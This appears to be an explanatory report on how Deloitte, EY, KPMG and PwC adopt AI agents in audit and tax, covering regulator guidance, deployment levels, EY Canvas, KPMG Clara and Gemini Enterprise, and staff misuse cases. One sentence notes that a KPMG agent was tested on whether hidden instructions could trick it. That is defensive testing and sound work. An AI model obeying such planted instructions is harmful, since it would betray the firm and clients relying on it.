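# AI agents at the large accounting firms: who adopts them, how fast, and why

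## How accounting firms work, and what an AI agent changes

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, are the world's largest accounting networks. They check companies' accounts, handle their taxes and advise them on many other matters. All four have given AI tools to their staff and are now adding AI agents, programs that work towards a goal through several steps without a person prompting each one. ICAEW's *Will 2026 be AI's year?* (2026), an article from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists an AI launch by each of the four during 2025. How much the firms can use these tools depends on how they divide their work, who owns the firms and who is responsible for the result.

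### Three businesses, many separate firms

Each network has three main service lines. In audit, also called assurance, accountants examine a company's yearly accounts and sign an opinion on whether the accounts contain errors big enough to mislead a reader. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, not certainty. The company pays for it, but investors and lenders rely on it, and regulators inspect how the auditors reached it. Tax staff work out what clients owe, file their returns and advise them on tax planning. Consulting and deals covers most other work, from installing new computer systems to valuing a takeover target. The client who buys this advice is usually the main judge of its quality.

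Consulting brings in the most money for the accounting networks. In the 2026 world survey by IAB, a trade publication, they earned about $120.6 billion from advisory services, including $43.7 billion at Deloitte. Audit revenue grew faster, at 5% compared with 3% for advisory.

Each of the four is a network of firms rather than a single company. PwC says its national partnerships, called member firms, are separate legal entities, partly because many countries require accounting firms to be locally owned. An English company coordinates strategy, brand, risk and quality but serves no clients. Each member firm is liable only for its own acts. Deloitte has a similar structure. Its member firms follow the laws and professional rules of their own countries, and some offer only some of the network's services.

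A "global" rollout therefore has to happen firm by firm. When Deloitte reported in its 2025 revenue announcement that it was adding agents to Omnia, its worldwide audit platform, it was describing a change to the platform, not when auditors in a given country could use it. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates audit and issues the auditing standards. Its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220 (Revised July 2021)* (2021), which covers quality on individual audits, makes the national firm responsible for making a network's tools usable by its own teams.

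The amount of new work this involves varies a good deal. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) certified automated tools in 2024. Certification is a firm's internal approval of a tool for a stated use, after evaluation and testing. Most of the six followed a process set by their global network. Two also required every global tool to have a named UK owner and pass a UK-level check. Others did no extra testing in the UK, though they usually took part in the global tests. The FRC thought the UK-level check effective, since confidentiality and audit method can raise questions specific to one country.

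### From the trainee to the signature

An engagement is one piece of work for one client, such as the audit of a company's accounts for one year. The team usually forms a pyramid, with junior staff at the base, fewer managers above them and a partner at the top. AI and offshoring now put this structure under pressure. The juniors gather and compare much of the evidence. They record each test in a workpaper, which sets out what they tested, the evidence they saw and their conclusion.

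UK standards require more experienced members of the team to direct, supervise and review the work of less experienced ones. How closely they review it is partly a matter of judgement. The FRC's standard allows a lighter review where the same person did the same work for the same client the year before and little has changed. It suggests more frequent contact with a newcomer.

The firm appoints an engagement partner to lead the audit and take responsibility for it and for the report that goes out in the firm's name. Before signing, the partner must review the papers on significant matters and difficult judgements, read the accounts and the draft report, and determine that the team has enough good evidence. On some audits, a second reviewer from outside the team must also finish a review before the partner can date the report. But the partner does not have to read every workpaper. Even before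 AI agents, partners relied on the people in between when they signed for tests they had not done and papers they had not opened.

The standard defines the engagement team as the partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures. It treats software separately, as a "technological resource" that the firm supplies, and warns that inappropriate use can lead to overreliance. On a plain reading, an agent that does a trainee's task does not join the engagement team. Its work enters the audit file through the people who ran it and reviewed it. A firm's policies may also ban them from using software it has not approved.

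### Assistant, agent and human in the loop

The definitions here come from the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published on 30 March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator.

AI assistants and AI agents both usually contain a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request, or prompt. With an assistant, which the FRC calls a non-agentic system, a person prompts each action and reviews the result as appropriate. An agent can carry out several tasks towards a goal "with some degree of autonomy". It moves from one step to the next, and may decide how to do so, without a person directing each step.

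That "some degree" covers a wide range. At one end, designers fix every step in advance and the agent only carries them out, perhaps referring doubtful cases to a person. At the other, the language model plans the work itself. Suppliers can fairly call either one an agent, so the label is a poor guide to how much freedom the software has.

A human in the loop is a person who directs, authorises or reviews what the system does while it runs. With an assistant, the person does this prompt by prompt. With an agent, the person may set the goal, supply information and then step in only at control points chosen by the designers, such as when a draft is ready or before the agent takes a certain action. An agent can therefore have a human in the loop who never looks at most of what it did.

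### One sale, checked three times

Suppose a pump maker has recorded a £48,000 sale on 29 December, two days before its financial year ends. An auditor needs to establish that the sale happened, that the amount is right and that it belongs in this year's accounts. The evidence is the customer's order, the invoice and the shipping record. The order and the invoice agree, but the shipping record shows that the pumps left the warehouse on 3 January. Under the contract, the customer owned them only from that point, so the sale belongs in next year's accounts.

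A junior auditor working alone gets the documents from the client, compares names, quantities, prices and dates, and sees the January date. The junior then looks up the contract terms and writes a workpaper that reports an exception. Even this small task takes judgement, since a five-day gap matters at the end of December but would hardly matter in July. More senior staff handle the harder question of whether this was a slip or the company has been pulling sales forward to improve its results for the year. The manager may want more late-December sales tested, and if the sums are significant, the partner will have to consider them before signing.

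**A junior with an assistant.** Now the junior uploads the three documents and asks the assistant to compare them. The factsheet version of the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* lists matching supporting documents to samples among the current and potential uses of these tools. The typing goes faster, but the junior still chooses what to ask. If the junior asks only whether the customer, quantity and price agree, the assistant will correctly answer yes and won't mention the shipping date. So the junior has to judge whether the answer is correct and whether it covers everything that needs checking. The manager and the partner do what they did before.

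An AI agent receives a goal, such as testing 40 sales against their documents, instead of a question. It finds the files, extracts the details, compares them, searches again where a shipping record is missing and drafts one workpaper for the whole batch. The workpaper lists 37 sales as clean and three as exceptions, including the pump sale. A person then reviews it.

Much of the judgement now falls to the firm's designers and the reviewer. Before the audit begins, the designers decide what counts as a match and how large a gap between dates the agent may ignore. If they allowed a week, the agent marks the pumps as clean. The reviewer can easily check the three exceptions, but also has to decide how many of the 37 clean sales to open. In the first two versions, somebody handled every sale and could feel uneasy about one of them, which may not happen here. The reviewer also lacks the usual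 reason for trusting a colleague, which is having seen their work before. The reviewer has to rely on tests of the agent instead, and an update to the underlying model can make those tests out of date.

Using an AI agent does not change who is responsible for an audit. The FRC states that the firm and the engagement partner keep full responsibility for the audit's quality. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, a notice from the accountancy body ACCA, also says that the human auditor is always accountable. The partner may therefore have to answer for a comparison that the agent made and nobody on the team did.

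### Four levels of deployment

Firms publish numbers about AI, but most are hard to compare because they count different things. It helps to sort them into four levels, each a stronger claim than the one before. Access means that people have a tool, and regular use means that they open it often. The third level is agents inside client work, where an agent performs some step of a real engagement. The fourth is reliance, where the team treats the agent's output as part of its evidence and does not repeat the test by hand.

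The figures below all describe the same rollout on the same day at a hypothetical firm with 10,000 staff that performs 2,000 audits a year.

| Level | What the firm counts | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff with a licence | 9,000 of 10,000 | "90% of our people have AI" |
| Regular use | Staff who use it at least once a week | 4,000 of 10,000 | "40% use AI every week" |
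| Agents inside client work | Audits in which an agent performs a step | 300 of 2,000 | "Agents at work on 15% of audits" |
| Reliance | Audits in which the team relies on an agent's output | 40 of 2,000 | "2% of audits rely on agents" |

The firm could also announce that its staff have built 1,200 agents, but that claim fits none of the four levels. Most of those agents might draft emails or go unused after the day they were made. The first two rows count people and the last two count audits, so you can't calculate one pair from the other.

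The third and fourth levels differ in practice. The FRC notes that when a firm tries out a tool with a few teams before full certification, those teams often also carry out the ordinary procedure in full. An agent tested this way is used on a client's audit, but the audit opinion does not depend on it.

Many published figures show how many staff have access to AI tools, but few show how much they rely on them, and the firms themselves may not have that data. In its 2024 fieldwork, the FRC found that the six UK firms tracked mainly how many audit teams used their more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. At that time, the firms used generative AI only in aids such as chatbots, not in the tools that assess risks or gather evidence. Their use of AI has changed since, but perhaps less than the announcements suggest. As late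 as March 2026, Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, said in PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* that adoption of AI in audit was accelerating and that "agentic AI is expected to follow".

### What "early" and "cautious" mean

Some evidence suggests that old firms are bolder than new ones, contrary to the common view. According to the ICAEW article, the Big Four are well ahead because of their resources, while DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, writes that much of the wider audit market seems to be waiting before it commits serious money. But the ICAEW article relies largely on product launches, which don't show how many people use a product or what they trust it to do.

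"Early" and "cautious" can each refer to when a firm adopted a tool, what share of its staff the tool reaches, or how much an agent does before a person checks it. The last is the hardest to see from outside, because "a human reviews the output" can mean that the reviewer reopens every document, reopens only the exceptions, or looks only at the overall result. In a hypothetical example from the FRC, a tool scores each sales contract for risk and picks out the ones for auditors to test, and by default nobody rechecks the scores contract by contract.

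A firm can be ahead on one measure and behind on another, and its position can differ between service lines and countries within one network. A firm that gave every employee an assistant in 2023, but whose agents stop for approval after each document, is early on the first two measures and cautious on the third. A ten-person practice that bought its first agent last month and lets it finish a whole batch of sales before anyone checks the work started later but is taking more risk.

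## EY puts agents into its audit platform

In April 2026 EY began adding AI agents to EY Canvas, the software its auditors already use every day. When EY (2026) announced the launch, it said Canvas covers the work of 130,000 assurance staff on 160,000 audits in more than 150 countries and territories. Consulting.ca's *EY integrates agentic AI into audit platform* (2026) gives the 160,000 as a yearly figure. Each year Canvas also processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's books.

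The figures of 130,000 staff and 160,000 audits measure the size of the platform. EY (2025) gave the same figures for an earlier set of AI tools in its results for the 2025 financial year, before the agents were introduced. EY had 130,898 people in assurance in June 2025, so the 130,000 includes roughly everyone in the service line, whether or not they have used an agent.

### One assistant, with other agents behind it

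EY started with four agents, according to Claw Times, a news site for people who build agents. One is a core assistant, and the other three search documentation, summarise it and take over administrative tasks. Claw Times took the count from Business Insider's interview with Marc Jeschonneck, who leads the overhaul of EY's assurance business. AllMind's *EY's new AI agents will be a steep learning curve*, another summary of the interview, gives the same count. EY did not say in its release how many agents it had launched.

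The agents draw on about 20 smaller functions, which Claw Times calls modular capabilities. The agents can combine these functions in different ways, so the system can do more as EY connects more data to it.

In a paper on its "agentic workforce", EY (2025) describes an agent as having four parts: a model that interprets language, the data it can draw on, defined inputs that start it, and an output in a fixed form. A multi-agent system is two or more agents working towards one goal. In Canvas, the auditor uses a single assistant, and the software behind it calls on whatever else the request needs.

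In the pump maker example, the audit manager might want to see everything the team has concluded about late-December sales. In a system like this, the manager asks the assistant, which passes the request to the agent that searches the audit file. That agent finds the relevant workpapers, and a language model summarizes their conclusions. The manager can then have the assistant ask the client for a missing shipping record and assign the follow-up to a junior.

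Jeschonneck's main selling point for the agents in Canvas is that they can already reach the audit data, so nobody has to upload anything. With Microsoft Copilot, the general office assistant that EY also uses, auditors have to find the files and upload them. Direct access saves time, but the manager no longer chooses which papers the software reads. If the search misses the one workpaper that recorded an exception, the summary may still look complete.

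Canvas runs on Microsoft's Azure, Foundry and Fabric. Azure is a cloud computing service. In a case study of its wider AI platform, EY describes Foundry as a catalogue of 11,000 AI models and Fabric as the system that brings data together. EY's launch announcement did not name the models that run in Canvas.

### What worked in April, and what EY promises for 2028

At launch, the system could assign tasks, request information and draft review notes, according to Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits*. It could also gather all the conclusions on one matter from across an audit file, and find and summarise accounting and auditing guidance. These are steps in client work, so the launch reaches the third level of deployment (agents inside client work), but none of them tests whether a number in the accounts is right.

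EY expected to add that kind of work later in 2026. It told Accounting Today that the platform would reconcile documents to external evidence and help teams draft standard workpapers. According to the Business Insider interview, two agents were also due soon, one for reconciliations and one that reviews auditors' workpapers and suggests improvements.

If an agent reconciles records, as the junior did by hand for the pump maker, the team might use the result as audit evidence, which it could not do with a task list or a summary of guidance. The planned drafting and reviewing functions raise a different problem, because one agent could write a workpaper and another could correct it before a person reads either version. Jeschonneck did not describe such a chain in either account.

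EY said the launch "immediately embeds AI in all phases of the audit", and that it expects the technology to support all audit activities by 2028. These claims differ because an audit has only a few phases, such as planning, testing and reaching a conclusion, but each contains many activities. An assistant that looks up guidance can make the first claim true by helping a little in every phase. Bloomberg Law's *EY Weaves Advanced AI Into Corporate Financial Audits Globally* (2026) described the plan more carefully, saying that agents will touch each step of the audit over the next two years. Even in 2028, "support" could mean anything from finding the right paragraph of a standard to carrying out a whole test.

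As with other global rollouts, it is unclear what each national firm has turned on. In EY's *Redefining the future of audit for the AI era*, the US member firm says it is "on a journey" towards workflows in which agents support defined tasks.

EY has since given few details of progress. In August, *EY leverages AI for audit* (Accounting Today, 2026) quoted Sandra Oliver, EY's global assurance talent leader, as saying that the platform's automation "touches" 130,000 people. In October, *EY revenue hits USD $57 billion as AI demand surges* (Bacudo, 2026) reported EY's statement that 130,000 assurance professionals "now use AI tools". The wording has become stronger since April, but the number is the same. Neither article mentions whether EY has released the reconciliation and review agents.

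In the August article, Michel Porter, who leads EY's assurance analytics, put the acceleration from AI at about 125% to 150%. Taken literally, this means that auditors work 2.25 to 2.5 times as fast and need 56% to 60% less time. If Porter meant 125% to 150% of the old speed, they need 20% to 33% less time. Either way, the estimate combines the agents in the platform with the assistants that people use on their own, so it doesn't isolate the agents' contribution.

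### The tax agents, the agent counts and Copilot

EY had started with tax a year earlier. In March 2025 it launched the EY.ai Agentic Platform, a system it developed with the chipmaker Nvidia for building and running agents. Sibayan (2025), in *Big Four Now Using Agentic AI to Boost Staff Productivity*, reported that EY would give up to 150 agents to 80,000 tax staff within three months. Raj Sharma, one of EY's global managing partners, said the firm chose tax partly because it had so much tax data of its own. The agents were meant for common, slow jobs, such as working out how foreign tax rules apply to a client.

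The 80,000 figure again covers a whole service line and is somewhat high, since EY counted 75,314 people in tax that June. EY also said the first agents would support more than 3 million tax compliance deliverables, such as returns, and help reshape over 30 million tax processes. In October 2025, seven months after the launch, EY still presented these numbers as plans for the coming year, so they are not evidence that agents were already being used in client work.

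EY's counts of agents are harder to interpret. In its October 2025 results, EY listed 1,000 AI agents among the products of more than $1 billion a year in development spending. In the undated case study, it counted over 50,000 after nine months of EY.ai, but these were in "experimentation and development". The two counts probably measure different things. The platform includes Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for making agents, and a marketplace where staff can create and find them, so the larger number may include many small personal experiments.

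Jeschonneck is skeptical of such totals. Asked about the consulting firm McKinsey, which says it has 25,000 agents, he replied that anyone who builds thousands of them has "probably" not understood how the technology works. EY says it has built 50,000, twice as many as McKinsey. But its audit platform started with four agents, which are more useful for understanding how EY audits than the total is.

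EY rolled out Copilot separately. Microsoft described an early stage at which 100,000 EY staff had it, and EY's *Microsoft Copilot Implementation Services* later put the figure at 150,000 licences. In May 2026, EY (2026) announced that it was extending Copilot to all of its more than 400,000 people. It said the first 150,000 users had become 15% more productive and had put the gain into client work and learning, but it did not explain how it had measured this. About half the workforce had a licence at the end of June, and nearly everyone had one by October.

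The table sorts EY's main figures by the four levels of deployment.

| Figure | Date | What it counts | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | March 2025 | Tax staff due to receive agents | Access, as a plan |
| 1,000 | October 2025 | Agents among EY's AI products | None |
| Over 50,000 | Undated | Agents in experimentation and development | None |
| 130,000 | April 2026 | Staff whose daily work runs through Canvas | Access |
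| 160,000 | April 2026 | Audits a year on Canvas | Access; EY does not say how many use an agent |
| 203,000 | End of June 2026 | Copilot licences | Access |
| 381,000 | October 2026 | Copilot licences | Access |
| Over 80% | Undated | Staff who use EYQ, EY's in-house AI chat system | Use, with no frequency given |

No figure in the table reaches the fourth level, reliance.

### Who checks the agents

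EY said that the April launch followed "extensive and successful testing and piloting". Jeschonneck told Accounting Today that the work had begun four years earlier, and that the firm had learned from real internal use where agents help and how much human review they need. Porter said that EY tests the agents against accuracy standards before release, and that a preparer and a reviewer then check the agents' output. The firm also requires certification and security approval for its AI tools. EY did not give the accuracy standard, the number of pilot audits or the share of wrong answers in any of these statements, so outsiders cannot judge from them how strict the process is.

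The US firm describes its staff as "reviewers and validators of the output", but Jeschonneck told Business Insider that auditors will need "quite a level of experience" to review what the reconciliation agents produce. Juniors have usually gained that experience by doing the repetitive checks that the agents will now take over. Claw Times quotes him as saying that the way into the job is "potentially not that much easier right away" for the youngest staff.

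EY plans to replace some of this practice with training. New staff will work through realistic audit scenarios, with short videos built into the platform. Jeschonneck argues that skilled graduates don't need to repeat a task thousands of times to understand it. That may be true of learning how a reconciliation works. It is harder to know whether a simulation also teaches someone to notice when a match that looks clean is odd, and EY will only find out once people trained this way are reviewing real audits.

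Offshore staff add another step between the evidence and the partner who signs the audit report. EY's Global Delivery Services supports member firms' client teams from shared centres. EY counts these staff under "Global Entities", together with other global functions. That group had 81,990 people in June 2025, about a fifth of EY's total, and had grown by 9.4% in a year, while EY as a whole grew by 3.4%. EY did not mention the delivery centre staff when it launched the agents, so it is unclear which of them will run the new tools. If a colleague in a delivery centre runs the reconciliation and sends over the workpaper, the local reviewer has to judge both the agent's work and how carefully the colleague checked it.

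EY is also still working out whether its agents are worth the money. In August, Umesh (2026) reported in *EY to add “agent economics” role to scrutinise AI spending* that the firm was hiring a head of agent economics to run a new office. The office will track where AI spending has a real effect and coordinate agents across the business so that departments do not each build their own. EY says in its case study that it is "still early to measure the full impact" of the platform.

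### Better inspections, but not because of the agents

EY's best evidence of audit quality is its 2025 inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 5% of the EY audits it examined, down from 28% the year before. EY attributed the drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI.

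The agents can't have caused this improvement, because EY launched them afterwards. Jenkins (2026), in *AI*, a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, notes that the results don't reflect the generative and agentic tools EY introduced in 2026. The AI tools EY brought in during 2025 may also have played little part, since Richard Jackson, the firm's AI leader for assurance, said that future inspections would show their benefit (Bloomberg Tax, *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains*, 2025).

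EY had made other changes that could explain much of the drop. It had standardised how its teams work, given difficult accounting questions to central specialists, dropped some clients and moved more than two-thirds of the work to before the client's year end. Rates also fell at its rivals, from 14% to 9% at Deloitte, from 16% to 9% at PwC and from 20% to 13% at KPMG. Jenkins finds it hard to imagine that technology did not help them all, but the inspection rates alone don't show how much of the improvement came from technology.

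When EY launched its tax agents, Nicole Wright, an accounting professor at James Madison University, warned that such models may keep returning the same answers and make it harder for the profession to adapt when rules or markets change. The risk is greater on a shared platform, because an agent that misapplies a new rule could repeat the mistake on audits in many countries, whereas a junior auditor's mistake affects only a few clients.

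### How cautious is EY?

EY adopted agents early in tax but not in audit. In October 2025, Bloomberg Tax reported that the US firms of PwC and KPMG were already using agents in audits, while EY's were due the following year. EY has been much bolder in how widely it deploys AI. It built the agents into a platform that its whole assurance business uses, and it has extended Copilot to almost all its staff.

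EY has been most careful about how much an agent does before a person checks it. Jackson said in 2025 that the first agents would go into lower-risk areas of the audit, and the functions available at launch fit that plan. If an agent assigns a task to the wrong person or drafts a poor review note, somebody will probably notice soon. A wrong match in a reconciliation is easier to miss, especially if the reviewer opens only the exceptions. Once the reconciliation agent is in use, how cautious EY remains will depend on what it asks reviewers to reopen, which can't be judged from its counts of staff and audits.

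## KPMG goes from prototypes to staff who build their own agents

In late 2024 KPMG wanted to be a leading early adopter of AI agents. Swami Chandrasekaran, the head of its AI and Data Labs, told CIO Dive that the firm had "prototyped and incubated" several agents, including one for audit teams, but had put none into production. He said KPMG first wanted to understand what the agents did, and did not want them doing things it could not control.

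This caution applied to agents but not to AI assistants. According to KPMG (2025), its auditors began receiving Copilot in April 2024, and in July the firm announced generative AI inside its audit platform, Clara, for 90,000 of them.

### Agents that test expenses

The first audit agents followed within months. In April 2025 KPMG announced that agents in Clara would help auditors with expense vouching (checking recorded expenses against invoices or receipts), examining accrued expenses (costs that belong to the year although the bill has not yet arrived), and searching for unrecorded liabilities (debts a company has left out of its accounts). KPMG said it aimed to support more than 95,000 auditors. Like EY's 130,000, that figure is the number of intended users, not actual users.

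Thomas Mackenzie, the US firm's chief technology officer for audit, explained the expense agent to Adam Zaki of CFO.com. Auditors used to do the whole job by hand. Now the agent identifies which expenses need testing, reads the documents, extracts the dates and amounts, runs the test and produces the workpaper, and a person reviews the result. The process resembles the batch of 40 sales in the pump maker example, except that the agent also helps choose what to test. EY's launch a year later included no test of this kind.

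Mackenzie would like agents to test every transaction instead of a sample, which should turn up more errors. But testing every recorded expense won't reveal unrecorded bills, so auditors still have to search for those separately. Full testing also gives reviewers more work. If an agent flags 1% of a client's 50,000 expenses, reviewers have to look into 500 exceptions, and they are unlikely to reopen more than a few of the other 49,500.

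KPMG pilots a new tool, deploys it to a limited group, and then expands its use. Mackenzie admitted that this is "not the fastest path", but said it lets the firm show regulators that the technology improves audits. "We can't get too far ahead of them," he said. He did not tell Zaki how many audits used the expense agent, or whether teams still repeated its tests by hand. The agent has reached the third level of deployment, work inside client engagements, but there is no figure for the fourth, reliance.

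A year later, KPMG was ready to let agents direct other agents. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) described a pilot, due as early as that summer, of "orchestration agents" that choose which agent suits a task and launch the next steps. KPMG planned to use them to audit revenue and physical assets such as equipment and warehouses. In the pump maker's audit, the manager might have asked for more late-December sales to be tested. An orchestration agent could start that extra test itself, but it could also fail to do so.

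On 17 November 2026, KPMG (2026) announced the US launch of KPMG Clara intelligence, in which auditors "direct and review agent-orchestrated workflows". The firm went from a planned pilot to a national launch in less than eight months.

### From 50 agents to tens of thousands of "personas"

While its audit business was adding agents to Clara, KPMG launched Workbench in June 2025 as a shared AI platform for the whole network (KPMG, 2025). Workbench supports Clara, the tax platform Digital Gateway and the advisory platform Velocity. At launch it had 50 tools, a mix of agents and simpler chatbots, with nearly a thousand more in development.

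Some member firms had started earlier. TechRadar's *Think your ChatGPT queries are long?* reports that KPMG's Australian firm began building specialised agents in 2024. One of them, TaxBot, used a prompt of about 100 pages and drew on partners' past advice and the tax code.

Specialists built these systems, but KPMG also encouraged ordinary staff to make their own. In Microsoft's *Reimagining work, rebuilding value* (2025), Steve Chase, KPMG's global head of AI, described "tens of thousands of personas", small uses of AI that employees had set up. One helps new recruits find templates and background, and KPMG says it cut their follow-up calls by 20%. Chase built another that compares new strategy presentations with the firm's existing AI plans.

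The US firm then gave all its staff Gemini Enterprise, a Google product for searching company data and building agents. Todd Lohr, a senior US partner, told CRN (*Google AI Star Partner KPMG On Scaling Gemini Enterprise*) that KPMG had almost 40,000 licences and that about 75% of the workforce was using the product within days. Consulting Magazine (2025) reported that nearly 90% of employees had accessed it within two weeks and had built nearly 700 no-code agents since late September. CFO Dive attributed the 700 figure to a KPMG release of 9 October, so staff had built the agents in roughly two weeks.

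In April 2026, KPMG made a stronger claim about the same two weeks. It said that more than 90% of its US professionals had been "actively using" the platform by the end of those two weeks, and that it had enabled more than 55,000 employees (KPMG, 2026). This claim is about regular use rather than access, though two weeks is little time to form a habit. The 700 agents are also few for such a large firm. Even if a different person built each one, fewer than 2% of licence holders had built an agent.

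### What a staff-built agent can reach, and who approves it

Lohr built an agent that prepares him for meetings with clients' senior executives. He gave it some of KPMG's published research and connected it to several of the firm's data sources. Before a meeting, the agent considers the executive's industry and whether they are a finance chief or a technology chief. It searches internal and outside material, then suggests questions to ask, questions to expect and points about the company. Lohr says he can be ready in 20 minutes, whereas he once needed days to find the right experts.

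If the agent gets something wrong, Lohr may ask a poor question in a meeting. The greater danger for an accounting firm is that an agent will show one client's information to people who should not see it. Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent* explains that the protection against this depends on how the builder supplies the data. When an agent reaches data through a connector, a link to a system such as a shared drive, each user gets answers only from material they already have permission to see. But anyone who can use the agent can ask about the contents of files that the builder uploads directly.

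Suppose a tax manager uploads the pump maker's contracts to an agent and shares the agent with 30 colleagues. All 30, including those with no right to open the files, can ask the agent about the contracts. If the manager had connected the agent to the client folder instead, the folder's permissions would still have applied.

By default, staff can share an agent with colleagues without approval, though a company can require an administrator to approve each request. The administrator reviews who will get the agent and can change the list, but the procedure Google describes does not include checking whether the agent's answers are right. Staff can share an agent with at most 1,500 individual accounts, and only administrators can share it with whole groups.

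These are the product's rules, and it is unclear which approval setting KPMG chose. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud, KPMG outline lessons learned from Gemini Enterprise deployments* reports that Chase told analysts the firm had spent a lot of time before the rollout testing whether connectors returned the right data with the right controls. KPMG presents these agents as modest tools. Aaron Purcell, KPMG's head of internal innovation, said in Cloud Wars' *How Gemini Enterprise Is Driving Internal Innovation at KPMG* (2026) that general users could create agents "for personal productivity".

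The rule is stricter on Workbench, where KPMG says every agent and tool carries a "Trusted AI stamp", meaning the firm has assessed it against ten principles. It is unclear whether agents that employees make in Gemini Enterprise need the stamp. In June 2026, about eight months after US staff had built their first 700 agents, KPMG (2026) announced that it would adopt Microsoft's Agent 365 to manage, monitor and update agents across the network. Cole (2026) noted in *KPMG's AI Productivity System Goes Global* that KPMG had published no phased timetable.

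KPMG went much further with at least one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews staff by voice and turns their expertise into material others can use. CFO Dive reported in August 2026 that the agent had passed more than 900 technical tests and received an outside certificate under a standard for AI agents. Among other things, the tests checked whether the agent invented answers and whether hidden instructions could trick it. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at the US firm, said that not every agent needs this, and that testing should match an agent's purpose, authority, access and possible impact.

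That is sensible, but an agent's purpose can change after someone has assessed it. A colleague might start using a meeting-preparation agent to draft tax advice without its builder ever knowing. The risks would be higher still in audit. Microsoft has described plans for a version of Clara in which auditors build and combine their own agents to automate substantive testing, the part of an audit that looks for errors in the numbers themselves. Those agents would no longer be just "personal productivity" tools, because they would produce audit evidence.

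### Claude arrives in tax first

In May 2026, KPMG (2026) announced a global alliance with Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. All 276,000 people in the KPMG network would get access to Claude. KPMG would also build Claude and Anthropic's agent tools into Digital Gateway, which already holds KPMG's tax data, its own software and its clients' data. KPMG staff and clients can build agents there, starting with tax and legal work.

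Rema Serafi, who leads tax at the US firm, said that an agent to help clients adjust to changing tax rules once took weeks to build and now takes minutes. Her comparison covers only the time to build the agent. A tax specialist still has to check that it applies the new rule correctly, and that may now be the slowest part of the job.

KPMG called the alliance "exclusive" in its announcement, but Serafi and a colleague said in interviews for *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that it was not. KPMG kept its ties to Microsoft and Google, and PwC announced its own Claude deal the same week. In June KPMG said it would extend Copilot to the same 276,000 people. In July it formed an alliance with OpenAI, Gaetano (2026) reported in *KPMG working with OpenAI on new enterprise tech model*.

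The companies gave several reasons for starting with tax. Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of partnerships, told Lichtenberg that tax suited Claude because the work involves reasoning across long, complex documents and needs answers that people can trace and check. He also regarded KPMG as a leader in tax. Claude could be added to Digital Gateway, where much of the material was already in one place. EY had cited its own store of tax data when it too started with tax.

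The two companies did not explain why audit was not first, but it probably matters who relies on the work. A tax client can work in Digital Gateway alongside KPMG and question the result before using it, while investors who rely on an audit opinion cannot. Auditors must also stay independent of the companies they audit, and KPMG notes that it may not be allowed to offer some of these services to its audit clients.

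KPMG's tax staff got Claude first, but its auditors already had agents in Clara, the firm's audit platform, a year before the alliance. Those agents were narrower, each performing a set test, whereas tax staff got a general model to build their own agents with. The first extension of the new platform was also for tax, a tool KPMG (2026) added in June that tracks credits, grants and incentives in more than 120 countries.

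AI Tool Briefing's *KPMG Deploys Claude to 276K Staff* (2026) gave the end of September 2026 as the target for the full rollout, apparently based on information from Anthropic. AESOP Academy (2026) also gave September for full deployment on Microsoft Azure, but this might refer to the platform rather than the staff. Neither KPMG's announcement nor Anthropic's *KPMG integrates Claude across its core business and workforce* (2026) contains a date, so the target is doubtful. There also seems to be no public confirmation that all 276,000 people had access by then.

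### How well do staff use AI?

KPMG is one of the few firms to have publicly studied how its staff use AI. Its US firm worked with three accounting researchers at the University of Texas at Austin. *Behaviors Behind High-Impact AI Use* (KPMG, 2026) covers 1.4 million interactions by 2,597 users in back-office operations over eight months, an average of about 67 per user per month.

The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model evaluate each conversation, and they extracted more than 50 variables, according to Digital Today's report on the *Harvard Business Review* account. They then looked for patterns that set the most sophisticated users apart. Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues report in *Generative AI and Accounting* that nearly 90% of employees used AI regularly but only about 5% used it in a highly sophisticated way. In this sample, 5% is about 130 people.

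The best users wrote more detailed first requests and kept refining the answers. They switched between models to suit the task, told the AI what a good result would look like or asked it to check its own work, and gave it harder tasks. Employees above manager level were overrepresented among them, while juniors were more likely to use AI for personal tasks. KPMG nevertheless says that experience did not set the best users apart.

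The 5% refers to users, although Serafi told Lichtenberg that only 5% of the interactions led to "meaningful outcomes". The published summaries describe how those users behaved, not whether their work was better, and a long, careful conversation with an AI can still end in a wrong answer. The sample is also a poor guide to client work, because back-office staff do not sign tax advice or test a company's sales. The researchers studied people prompting an assistant, whereas reviewing an agent's finished workpaper takes a different skill, because the reviewer needs to spot what is missing.

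KPMG has nonetheless built training on the findings. *Sophisticated AI collaboration* recommends using AI often, refining the AI's first answers, writing more detailed requests and choosing the right tool for each task. Another programme, "Think, Prompt, Check", teaches staff to think before they ask and to test the answer. KPMG gave no before-and-after figures with the study, so it is hard to tell whether the training has raised the 5%.

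### Cheating in the AI course

A KPMG partner in Australia used AI to cheat in a course on using AI. During the training in July 2025, the partner downloaded the reference manual, as the course advised, but then broke the firm's rules by uploading it to an AI tool to answer an exam question. KPMG detected this through its monitoring in August, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG Australia penalises partner*. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reported that the partner, a registered company auditor, had to retake the test and pay a A$10,000 fine.

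The story is well supported. KPMG Australia's chief executive, Andrew Yates, told the *Australian Financial Review* that the problem was "a very hard thing to get on top of". HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* adds that the partner reported the matter to the professional body for accountants, and that the firm had identified 28 cases of AI-related misconduct that financial year with monitoring tools it introduced in 2024.

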